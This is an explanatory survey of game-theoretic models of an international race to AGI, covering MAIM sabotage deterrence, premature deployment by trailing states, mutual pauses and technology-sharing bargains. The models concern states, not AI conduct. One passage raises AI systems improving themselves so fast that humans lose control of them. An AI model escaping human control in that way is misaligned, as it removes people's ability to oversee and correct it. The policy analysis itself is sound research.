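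The result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the payoffs as supporters of a race see them: mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust would not change the decision. They reject this view, partly because it leaves out the danger of preventive war, which they consider especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

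An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, comes closer to the supporters' picture but describes it as horrifying. It predicts that Washington and Beijing will both keep going even if they think the technology is unsafe, and will switch on unfinished systems to avoid being second. This is a danger of a narrow lead, because a country two years behind has no system to switch on.

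### Sabotage as a deterrent

The threat of attack might also prevent a wide lead from forming, because a government that knows its rival will sabotage any attempt to get far ahead may decide not to try. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name deliberately modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

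*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, summarizes the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, and so will use force to prevent it, perhaps beginning with cyberattacks on data centers and going as far as strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as roughly the situation today and proposes to make it more orderly. Governments would say what kinds of AI development they would not accept and respond to violations in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the target a chance to back down.

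The theory of preventive war offers support for this idea. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes a joint article with Alexandre Debs that distinguishes shifts in power caused by economic growth from those caused by a decision to invest in weapons. Growth rarely produces large, rapid shifts. Most of these come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If rivals can see the decision perfectly, the state knows that a dangerous investment would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest and there is no war. In this model, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building.

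To illustrate the leader's choice roughly, suppose that in the worked example a conflict would also cost the leader 3. If it pulled far enough ahead to provoke an attack, it would have an even chance of winning 11 and would lose 3 to the conflict, for an average of 2.5. It does better to stay close to its rival if that would leave it with at least a quarter of the total value, or 2.75. The threat of sabotage then limits the lead without anyone having to carry it out.

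But AI doesn't fit Debs and Monteiro's distinction very well. Companies build advanced models mainly to sell them, and the same model can be a commercial product, a research assistant and a military tool. A government may therefore acquire a dangerous lead without deciding to make a military investment, and may find it hard to stop without damaging its economy. This makes the lead harder to deter, because deterrence works best against a decision that a government can choose not to make.

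MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. This distinction answers an objection that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a state might not know who had sabotaged it and might not be able to retaliate reliably. Neither problem matters much if the aim is to disable the project. However, nuclear deterrence has failed if anyone uses the weapons, while MAIM assumes that governments will carry out at least some sabotage, and each attack could lead to escalation.

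### Whether the threat would work

A deterrent threat needs a line that the other side knows not to cross. Wildeford points out that in nuclear deterrence the line is a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws its main line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this line is too blurred. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt to advanced AI development, so it doesn't object to deterrence in principle. But it argues that a company can let AI do a little more of its research each month, and there may never be a particular month that justifies an attack. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that would make autonomous research possible, is also difficult. A model trained to be better at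 ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can keep improving a model after its initial training in ways they did not foresee.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that precise red lines are useful but not essential. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws also influence behavior despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could begin with a vague line, clarify it in regular talks and, if talks failed, use minor sabotage as a warning.

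This answers the demand for perfect precision well, but it doesn't fully deal with gradual automation. An attack that takes down a power grid is a single event that everyone notices, while a rise in the share of research done by AI is hard to see from outside. A government that received a warning might sincerely believe it had done nothing new.

A state also can't easily enforce a line if it can't see who has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than supporters of MAIM acknowledge. Those supporters hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat isn't believable unless a state can detect violations, and it needs the inspections to detect them. A state could instead threaten other targets until its rival opened its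 laboratories, but that would be much closer to ordinary blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but this shows only that deterrence doesn't create the problem. Deterrence still suffers from it, because peace in Debs and Monteiro's model depends on visibility.

David Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, suggests that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival had time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say the process would take months to years, and that if it turned out to be faster, governments could agree on earlier lines with a larger margin of safety.

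Much of the case for deterrence depends on the estimated length of the final stage. It has to be fast enough for the leader to gain a decisive advantage before others catch up, or a rival would have little reason to risk a conflict. It also has to be slow enough for the rival to notice it, decide what to do and carry out an attack. Six months might meet both conditions, but two weeks would not. If governments aren't sure which to expect, the trailing side has a reason to attack early, perhaps while the leader is still doing ordinary research.

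The leader could also make its facilities harder to damage, but Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be difficult in the near future. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they cannot easily be built underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all this would take time and money that the leader would rather spend on staying ahead.

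MIRI is more skeptical of sabotage, concluding that it would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers monitor training closely and keep saved copies, so they can undo tampering by going back to an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware may be spread across many sites with different equipment and operators, and a company that noticed an attack could protect much of its hardware by switching off the power. MIRI also reports that players in exercises have often sabotaged each other's projects while both continued to make progress.

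Delay may greatly benefit the saboteur even if it does not deter the leader. In the worked example's wide-lead case, with a conflict that costs 3, waiting is worth 1. If a covert operation has an even chance of reducing the lead to a narrow one, and success improves the trailing side's prospects in a later fight to 1.5, the operation is worth 0.75 on average and makes sense at any lower cost. The leader might accept occasional setbacks in pursuit of superintelligence. The likely result is repeated sabotage, which would shorten the lead but also give both governments regular reasons to escalate.

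Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a sharper version of this objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up to avoid sabotage or continues and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. With made-up numbers, if a project costs 1 and success is worth 10, trying is worthwhile whenever the project has more than a 10 percent chance of surviving, so sabotage that fails one time in five would not deter the state.

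Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could be useful even against a determined rival. It could push the rival toward less dangerous methods, such as keeping humans involved in research, and force it to spend money on protection. A state that hardened its facilities and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, and others could then consider stronger measures.

This last step would be risky if governments took it literally. Under MAIM, other countries might treat the tighter laboratory security that Aschenbrenner wanted as preparation for a bid for dominance. But companies have ordinary reasons to protect their data centers and models, including crime and commercial espionage, so tighter security is a poor sign of hostile intent. If better defenses stopped cyberattacks but not missiles, the trailing side might have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

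MIRI sees a similar problem with stronger threats generally. If damaging the project isn't enough to deter a rival, the attacker must threaten something else the rival values, such as infrastructure unconnected to AI. Deterrence by denial, which works by making the project fail, then becomes deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to lead to a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might go further and prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

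MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Both are far easier to observe than the share of research done by AI, and an attacker would have years to respond instead of weeks. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and the leader would have to accept limits on its computing power long before anyone could show that its lead was dangerous.

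## The case that a middling lead is the most dangerous

A trailing side that is afraid to attack can instead gamble by deploying powerful AI before it knows how to control it, hoping that the system works before the leader wins. Some theorists think this makes a middling lead the most dangerous kind.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) compares such a contest to the end of a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and runners far behind tend to give up. Those in between know they can win, but only by cheating. The paper, a preliminary draft, turns this intuition into a formal model.

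### Deploying too early

In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give the winner a strategic advantage. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state either waits or deploys any version of the technology up to its own knowledge level. For example, a state at level 2 could wait, deploy a level-1 version it understands well, or deploy a level-2 version it has just learned to build. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

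Deploying can bring victory, a disaster that harms both states, or neither, in which case the race goes on. The risk of disaster is δ₀ if a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a smaller δ₁ if it deploys the version one level below. A level-1 version settles the race, through either victory or disaster, with probability 1 − σ₁, which Stafford and colleagues call "low-tech performance". A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk.

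Real governments face similar trade-offs. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which made a fast response more certain. He knew this also raised the risk of someone starting a nuclear war by mistake.

In this model, a state gets 0 if it wins, −e if its rival wins (where e is enmity), and −1 if there is a disaster. These are the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice*, each lowered by 1. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

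Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the trailing side is at level 1. Both can deploy a level-1 version, but the leader has had longer to learn how to use it safely, while for the trailing side it is the most advanced version available. The same capability is therefore more dangerous when the trailing side deploys it. If the trailing side reaches level 2, it can also deploy the level-1 version at the lower risk.

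### Why a losing state gambles

In one example, Stafford and colleagues set the chance that an attempt causes a disaster at 11 percent for a level-0 version (δ₀) and 1 percent for a level-1 version (δ₁), and the chance of moving up a level at 1 percent per period. If low-tech performance is 14 percent, a leader that deploys a level-1 version has a 13 percent chance of winning in each attempt, while the trailing side, still at level 0, has a 3 percent chance.

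Those are terrible odds, but with an enmity of 0.9 the alternative is worse. Progress is slow enough to leave out of a rough calculation. If the trailing side waits, the leader will probably settle the race, winning 13 times out of 14 and causing a disaster once. The trailing side can then expect

(13 × −0.9 + 1 × −1) / 14 = −0.91.

If the trailing side's own attempt settles the race, it wins 3 times out of 14 and causes a disaster 11 times, for an average payoff of −11/14, or about −0.79. It therefore prefers to gamble. If enmity were 0.6, waiting would be worth −0.63, and the trailing side would hold back.

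The next table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules with these numbers and including the slow growth of knowledge. In the tied case, both states are at level 2.

| Enmity | Behavior when one state is ahead | Risk when one is ahead | Risk when tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both wait until one reaches level 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | Both wait unless the trailing side catches up | 3.4% | 6.8% |
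| 0.6 | The leader deploys a level-1 version; the trailing side waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Both deploy level-1 versions | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.15, catching up is dangerous because it starts a race between two states that would otherwise have waited. At 0.6, catching up makes almost no difference. At 0.9, a lead is about six times as dangerous as a tie, and nearly all the extra risk comes from the trailing side's attempts.

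The leader may respond by taking more risk too. If it expects its rival to cause a disaster, it can try to prevent one by winning quickly. Stafford and colleagues compare this pressure to the incentives for preventive attack, although in their model neither state can attack the other's program.

### The exact condition

The paper's Proposition 2 says when a gap is more dangerous than a tie. It depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance:

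- If e(1 − σ₁) > τ, a gap is riskier than a tie.
- If 2δ₁ < e(1 − σ₁) ≤ τ, a tie is riskier than a gap.
- If e(1 − σ₁) ≤ 2δ₁, there is no risk in either case.

The lower boundary comes from the choice facing two tied states. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of getting there first, so each can expect −e/2. A state that deploys a level-1 version for one period accepts a δ₁ chance of disaster, but it also has a 1 − σ₁ chance of settling the race and no longer facing that expected loss. Deploying is worthwhile when

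δ₁ < (1 − σ₁) × e/2, or e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁.

In the example, this happens once enmity is above about 0.14.

The upper boundary, τ, is where the trailing side starts to gamble. It lies between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, where σ₂ is the chance that deploying a level-2 version settles nothing. In the example, that range is 0.02 to 0.15, and working through the trailing side's choice gives a τ of about 0.11. Enmity and low-tech performance can partly substitute for each other, but each must also be high enough on its own, because the trailing side won't deploy technology that is useless or take the gamble if it doesn't much mind losing.

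Stafford and colleagues prove this result for cases in which δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is intermediate, and knowledge advances either slowly enough or quickly enough. δ₀ must be low enough for a desperate trailing side to accept, but high enough for tied states to prefer the safer version. The model assumes that a more powerful version gives a better chance of winning. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and numerical tests suggest that the pattern holds more widely. When the model allows several stable outcomes, they use the one with the lowest risk, so the results describe rivals who avoid needless danger.

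### From a gap to a middling lead

In the main model, the only gap that matters is one level, so a trailing side is "hopeless" because its technology works badly rather than because it is further behind. If low-tech performance in the example were 12 percent instead of 14, the trailing side's attempt would have only a 1 percent chance of winning. That side would then wait even at an enmity of 0.9, and the risk with a gap would fall from 41 percent to about 8 percent.

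To conclude that a middling lead is the most dangerous, one has to assume that a longer lead makes the trailing side's technology less effective. This seems reasonable for cyberweapons, since a leader with much better AI might have fixed the flaws that its rival's tools exploit. It is less convincing for weapons such as nuclear bombs, which remain useful against an enemy with better ones.

An extension of the model gives mixed support to the claim that a middling lead is the most dangerous. It removes the perfectly safe third level, so states can be one or two levels apart and still face a risk of disaster. When enmity and low-tech performance are both high, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie. When either is low, a large gap is the safest. The danger therefore peaks in the middle only if a growing lead moves the trailing side from the first situation to the second. Stafford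 and colleagues also expect a peak in the middle when one side abandons the race, because extra effort and corner-cutting should matter most just before it gives up. They leave that case to future work.

When the model includes three states, two tied leaders and one trailing state are, under some intermediate conditions, safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. This result is relevant to a race in which several American companies are close together, although the model treats each competitor as an independent state.

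In the same model, better safety research can increase the overall risk of disaster. Take an example with an enmity of 0.3, where deploying the most powerful version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. A leader and a trailing side one level apart both wait, and the overall risk is about 4 percent. If safety research cuts that chance to 15 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 16 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It happens only when states would otherwise hold back. Between bitter rivals who are already deploying their most powerful systems, making those systems safer reduces the risk.

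Stafford and colleagues point out that outsiders could reduce the danger from a frustrated trailing side either by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that its rival quits. They recommend neither as a general policy. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk, so building trust may be better than trying to adjust the gap.

### When the trailing side stops cooperating

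In Roussel and colleagues' model of racing and pausing, a middling lead is also dangerous, but for a different reason. The trailing state is as likely as the leader to cause a catastrophe if it wins by racing, but it becomes less willing to join a pause as the lead grows.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** pausing together is the only stable outcome.
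- **Trust:** pausing together and racing together are both stable, so each state pauses only if it expects the other to.
- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the trailing side races.

Which one applies depends on the lead and on C, the harm from a catastrophe, measured as before. The numbers below use the earlier settings: W = 1 (winner takes all), s = 0.85 (a 15 percent risk from racing) and σ = 0.1 (the lower level of technological uncertainty, unrelated to the σ₁ above).

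With a lead of 0.1, the trailing side has a 27 percent chance of winning if both states pause. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 62 percent, but 15 percent of its victories end in catastrophe. A safe defeat is worth nothing to it, so pausing is worth 0.27 and racing is worth

0.62 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

The two are equal when C is about 2.8. If the trailing side thinks a catastrophe would be worse than that, it will match the leader's pause. The leader has much less to gain, since racing would raise its chance of winning only from 73 to 92 percent, so it will join a mutual pause if C is above about 0.4.

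The table repeats this for other leads and shows what happens when C is 3.

| Lead | Trailing side matches a pause if C is above | Leader matches a pause if C is above | Leader pauses even if its rival races if C is above | World at C = 3 | Chance of catastrophe at C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust | 0 or 15% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 | Trust | 0 or 15% |
| 0.13 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | Preemption | 15% |
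| 0.2 | 3.6 | Below 0 | 1.4 | Subversion | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | Below 0 | Below 0 | Subversion | 2.7% |

At a lead of zero, the states can avoid all risk if they trust each other. At 0.13, trust is no longer enough, because the trailing side would race even if it were certain the leader would pause. The leader isn't far enough ahead to pause alone, so both race. At 0.3, the leader is far enough ahead to pause alone, and the trailing side's gamble usually fails.

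The band of leads in which both must race is narrow at C = 3, from about 0.12 to 0.14, and much wider at C = 2, from about 0.03 to 0.17. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's speed in this model, so a lead can be converted into months by assuming how far pausing would set a state back. If the setback were six months, the wider band would run from roughly one month to seven, which covers most narrow leads and the lower half of the moderate range. If it were only two months, the whole band would fall within the narrow range.

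Whether a middling lead is the most dangerous also depends on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be (C). If C is below about 1.6, even tied states race, so a longer lead can only reduce the risk. If C is above about 4.2, the trailing side will match a pause at any lead. The risk rises from zero and then falls as the lead grows only if C is between those values and tied states trust each other. Without that trust, the risk is already 15 percent at a lead of zero, and widening the lead looks much better.

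Lower stakes make a pause easier, as in the earlier example of sharing the benefits. If C is 3 and a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of nothing (W = 0.7), the trailing side will match a pause at any lead.

### Do people behind take more risk?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers limited evidence on this behavior from a laboratory experiment in which 338 participants played companies competing in pairs. Each round, they chose either a safe move that advanced them one step or an unsafe move that advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more right away, but they increased the chance that a winner would lose everything it had earned.

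In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen the safe move, each step of advantage reduced a player's odds of choosing the unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version that left out players' first moves. When the player had just chosen the unsafe move and the opponent the safe one, each step of advantage slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe move. The opponent's previous move was a stronger predictor, since players tended to respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves of their own.

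The experiment can't show whether risk peaks at a middling gap, because the analysis treats each extra step as having the same effect on the odds. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster might harm both countries.

### Why a moderate lead might help a deal

A middling lead can also make an agreement possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the trailing side stops trying to build the most powerful AI and the leader shares some of its less advanced technology in return. The model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

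In this second model, also a preliminary draft, states pay for research that may produce useful discoveries but may also cause accidents that harm both sides. Any new discovery might produce transformative AI, which gives the first state to reach it a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to its rival. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, especially to a state that has them to itself.

Under the bargain, the trailing side does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the lead stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing permanently. The trailing side gets new technology without having to develop it, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both sides also suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

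In one example, a state doing research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI. The state that gets it then gains 1 in every later period and the other loses 4. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if they share it.

Both sides accept the deal only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the trailing side refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to give up valuable technology. A state needs five periods on average to make two discoveries, so if a period were a month, a gap of two would be a moderate lead of about five months.

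Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs only when discoveries are frequent, each has a small chance of producing transformative AI, the stakes are high, and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a wide enough lead also prevents a race, because the trailing side will accept a deal or drop out. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the size of the lead.

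The need for high stakes is surprising. When the cost of losing in the example falls from 4 to 1, the trailing side would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would never offer it, because it shares its technology only when it fears losing. Lowering the stakes makes the trailing side more cooperative in Roussel and colleagues' model, but here it can remove the leader's reason to cooperate.

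This bargain also partly solves the commitment problem. If the leader instead paid its rival to stop research, its lead would keep growing until the rival was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The rival might foresee this and refuse the money from the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the trailing side can still threaten to resume the race. Aschenbrenner's plan to pull far ahead before offering China a deal would give up the credibility that this threat lends the leader's promise.

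The agreement doesn't always need perfect inspections. Stafford and Trager find that it can work even if the trailing side can do research in secret, when the small chance of winning isn't worth the expense and the risk of an accident that would expose the research. They also find that an agreement can work when the leader can hide its discoveries, as long as it shares something on a fixed schedule.

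### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how such a bargain might come about. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between those that had them and those that didn't. American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had a strong reason to win them over. The final treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

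Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The countries without the bomb were close enough to building it to have bargaining power but far enough away to value help. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about forty could build them. It is hard to say how much technology sharing contributed to this, since many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection. Some research even finds that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to pursue weapons.

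The comparison with the United States and China is also imperfect. The superpowers made their offer to weaker countries, many of them allies, and did not ask each other to give up the bomb. Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons are also easier to tell apart than civilian and military AI, so the United States might struggle to share useful technology without helping China develop the systems it was supposed to give up. Stafford and Trager count relaxing export controls as one way to share technology.

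### Why the models disagree

A moderate lead can encourage reckless deployment in *Safety Not Guaranteed* but make a bargain possible in *The IAEA Solution*. The papers share two authors, and their results are compatible because the models allow different actions.

The most important difference is whether states can make and enforce agreements. Stafford and colleagues assume that a state's behavior depends only on the two sides' current knowledge, so it can't reward past restraint or punish a broken promise. Stafford and Trager let each side threaten to resume the race and the leader transfer knowledge. This makes waiting much more attractive to the trailing side, which receives new technology while it waits.

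The models also differ on whether a state can win from behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the trailing side can deploy an inferior system at any time and might win with it. In *The IAEA Solution*, it must first catch up and can't do so faster by accepting more danger, so a last-minute gamble isn't possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* goes further by assuming that only the most advanced system creates a risk, so a follower can race at full speed without adding any danger until it catches up.

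Roussel and colleagues' model also allows a mutual pause, in which both states stop. This is easiest to accept when they are tied, because neither gives up more than the other. In the technology-sharing deal, only the trailing side stops, so it will accept the deal only if it is far enough behind to think it would probably lose otherwise.

If the United States has a moderate lead, much depends on what China could do with a system several months behind the best one. If that system could give China a decisive advantage, its frustration at being behind would be a serious danger. If only the best system could give such an advantage, China would have less reason to deploy an unsafe system and more reason to bargain, as long as the United States was worried enough about being overtaken to offer something valuable.

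## The case that stakes and intentions matter more than the size of the lead

Models of a middling lead can support opposite policies when the stakes change. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the same gap can be harmless or far more dangerous than a tie, depending on the enmity between the rivals. In Roussel and colleagues' model, sharing the prize can persuade a reluctant trailing side to pause. Some writers conclude that governments should worry less about who is ahead and by how much, and more about what each side thinks it would lose by coming second.

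### Whether winning would be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Dominating a rival might require a lead of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas supporters of a race seem to assume that at some level a one-level lead is enough. If dominance does require such a large lead, reaching level 30 a few weeks before a rival would be worth little.

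They also doubt that anyone could open such a large gap. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that was falling behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, add that ten times as much computing power yields much less than ten times the performance, which makes it hard to keep widening a lead. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how quickly better AI can produce them.

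One objection is that AI systems might start improving themselves so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid self-improvement would also make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, and a state can't dominate its rivals with AI that it doesn't control.

They use these doubts to revise the race supporters' payoffs from the earlier example. They cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory might not be decisive. Mutual restraint stays at 3 and holding back alone stays at 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

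That is true only in a narrow sense. With these payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. If racing while its rival held back were worth 2, the state would do better by holding back whenever it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to hold back too.

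Their better argument is that a state's decision whether to race affects its rival's. An American race might convince China that it had to race too. In 2025, they argued that no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. They also warned that talk of a race could start one.

The ladder argument lowers the stakes of a narrow lead but not of a very wide one, so the size of the gap still matters. If dominance takes a gap of fifteen levels, a government that is two levels behind can relax, but one that is ten behind and falling further has good reason to track the gap.

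### When restraint pays

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the stakes to a few variables. Two countries each choose a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

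Suppose the rival keeps to the normal pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The country therefore accelerates if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, in which each will hold back if it expects the other to.

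The table gives one country's payoffs when A is 100 and x is 0.25.

| Second place (B) | Catastrophe cost (c) | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 | Coordination |
| 70 | 10 | 85 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 75 | Coordination |

In the second row, a greater fear of catastrophe ends the dilemma. In the third, the danger is the same as in the first, but the dilemma still ends because coming second is less bad.

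But fear of catastrophe never makes a country hold back while its rival accelerates, because it suffers the harm from catastrophe, c, either way and may as well try to win. To hold back, it must think the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 67 percent in the second row, and it would fall to 10 percent if c were 200.

The countries in this model start level, so its results alone can't show that a lead is unimportant. Suppose instead that one country is well ahead, with a 90 percent chance of being first if both hold back and 95 percent if it accelerates alone. The trailing side can raise its chance from 10 to 30 percent by accelerating alone. With the first row's payoffs, accelerating gains the leader 0.05 × 80, or 4, which is less than the expected loss from catastrophe of 10. It gains the trailing side 16, so that side accelerates.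 With the third row's payoffs, the trailing side gains only 6 and would join a pause. This is good evidence that stakes matter more, since the same lead produces a race with the first row's payoffs but permits a pause with the third's, although the lead still determines which side is tempted to accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues also examine a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. In an example that again uses the first row, a country earns 2 in a round without AGI if both hold back, 1 if both accelerate and 3 if it accelerates alone. The threat then sustains restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 50%. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Restraint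 therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, and better monitoring makes it easier.

The model assumes that both governments assess the risks and rewards identically. In reality, one might fear a catastrophe that the other thinks unlikely, and the second would race even if the first held back. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two countries to share information about the risks as well as inspect each other's work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, similarly finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

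In Abraham and colleagues' model, somebody always builds AGI, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also considers the case where neither side does. If its rival pauses, a state gains by building alone only if the expected benefit of a safe victory outweighs the expected harm of doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as victory is good, pausing is better once the chance of doom exceeds 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

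In that essay's model, the badness of losing doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody loses if nobody builds, but it does affect how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Suppose victory is worth 1, doom −9 and a mutual pause 0, and the winner has a 20 percent chance of causing doom. If losing without doom is worth −1, the state should pause when it is more than 44 percent confident. If it is worth −5, the state needs to be more than 71 percent confident.

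A lead also matters here when the danger is small, because a confident leader may be the one that refuses a deal. If losing is worth −1, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning would rather race than join a mutual pause when the risk of doom is below about 6 percent, while a state with an even chance would always prefer the pause.

### Why shared ruin may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy AGI. In this model, the first to deploy pays a cost, I, and has a probability π of getting safe AGI worth V. Otherwise, both sides suffer ruin, D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

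- **Leader:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same for the leader (whoever deploys first) and the follower, so it cancels when a country compares the two positions. Deploying first is therefore better than following whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose safe AGI is worth 60, ruin is worth −100, deploying subtracts 10, and the chance of safety is 50 percent. Deploying first is worth 30 − 50 − 10, or −30. Following is worth −50. Each country therefore prefers to deploy first even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls the range of values for safe AGI in which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 20, above which deploying first is better than following, to 120, above which deploying first is also better than nobody deploying. If ruin were worth −1,000, the region would still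 start at 20 but extend to 1,020.

This result assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster, so waiting doesn't make disaster less likely. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from striking can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

Abraham and colleagues' model contains the same cancellation once the rival has accelerated. Tan attributes the difference between the two papers to timing, since Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to start a race and Tan studies a race already under way.

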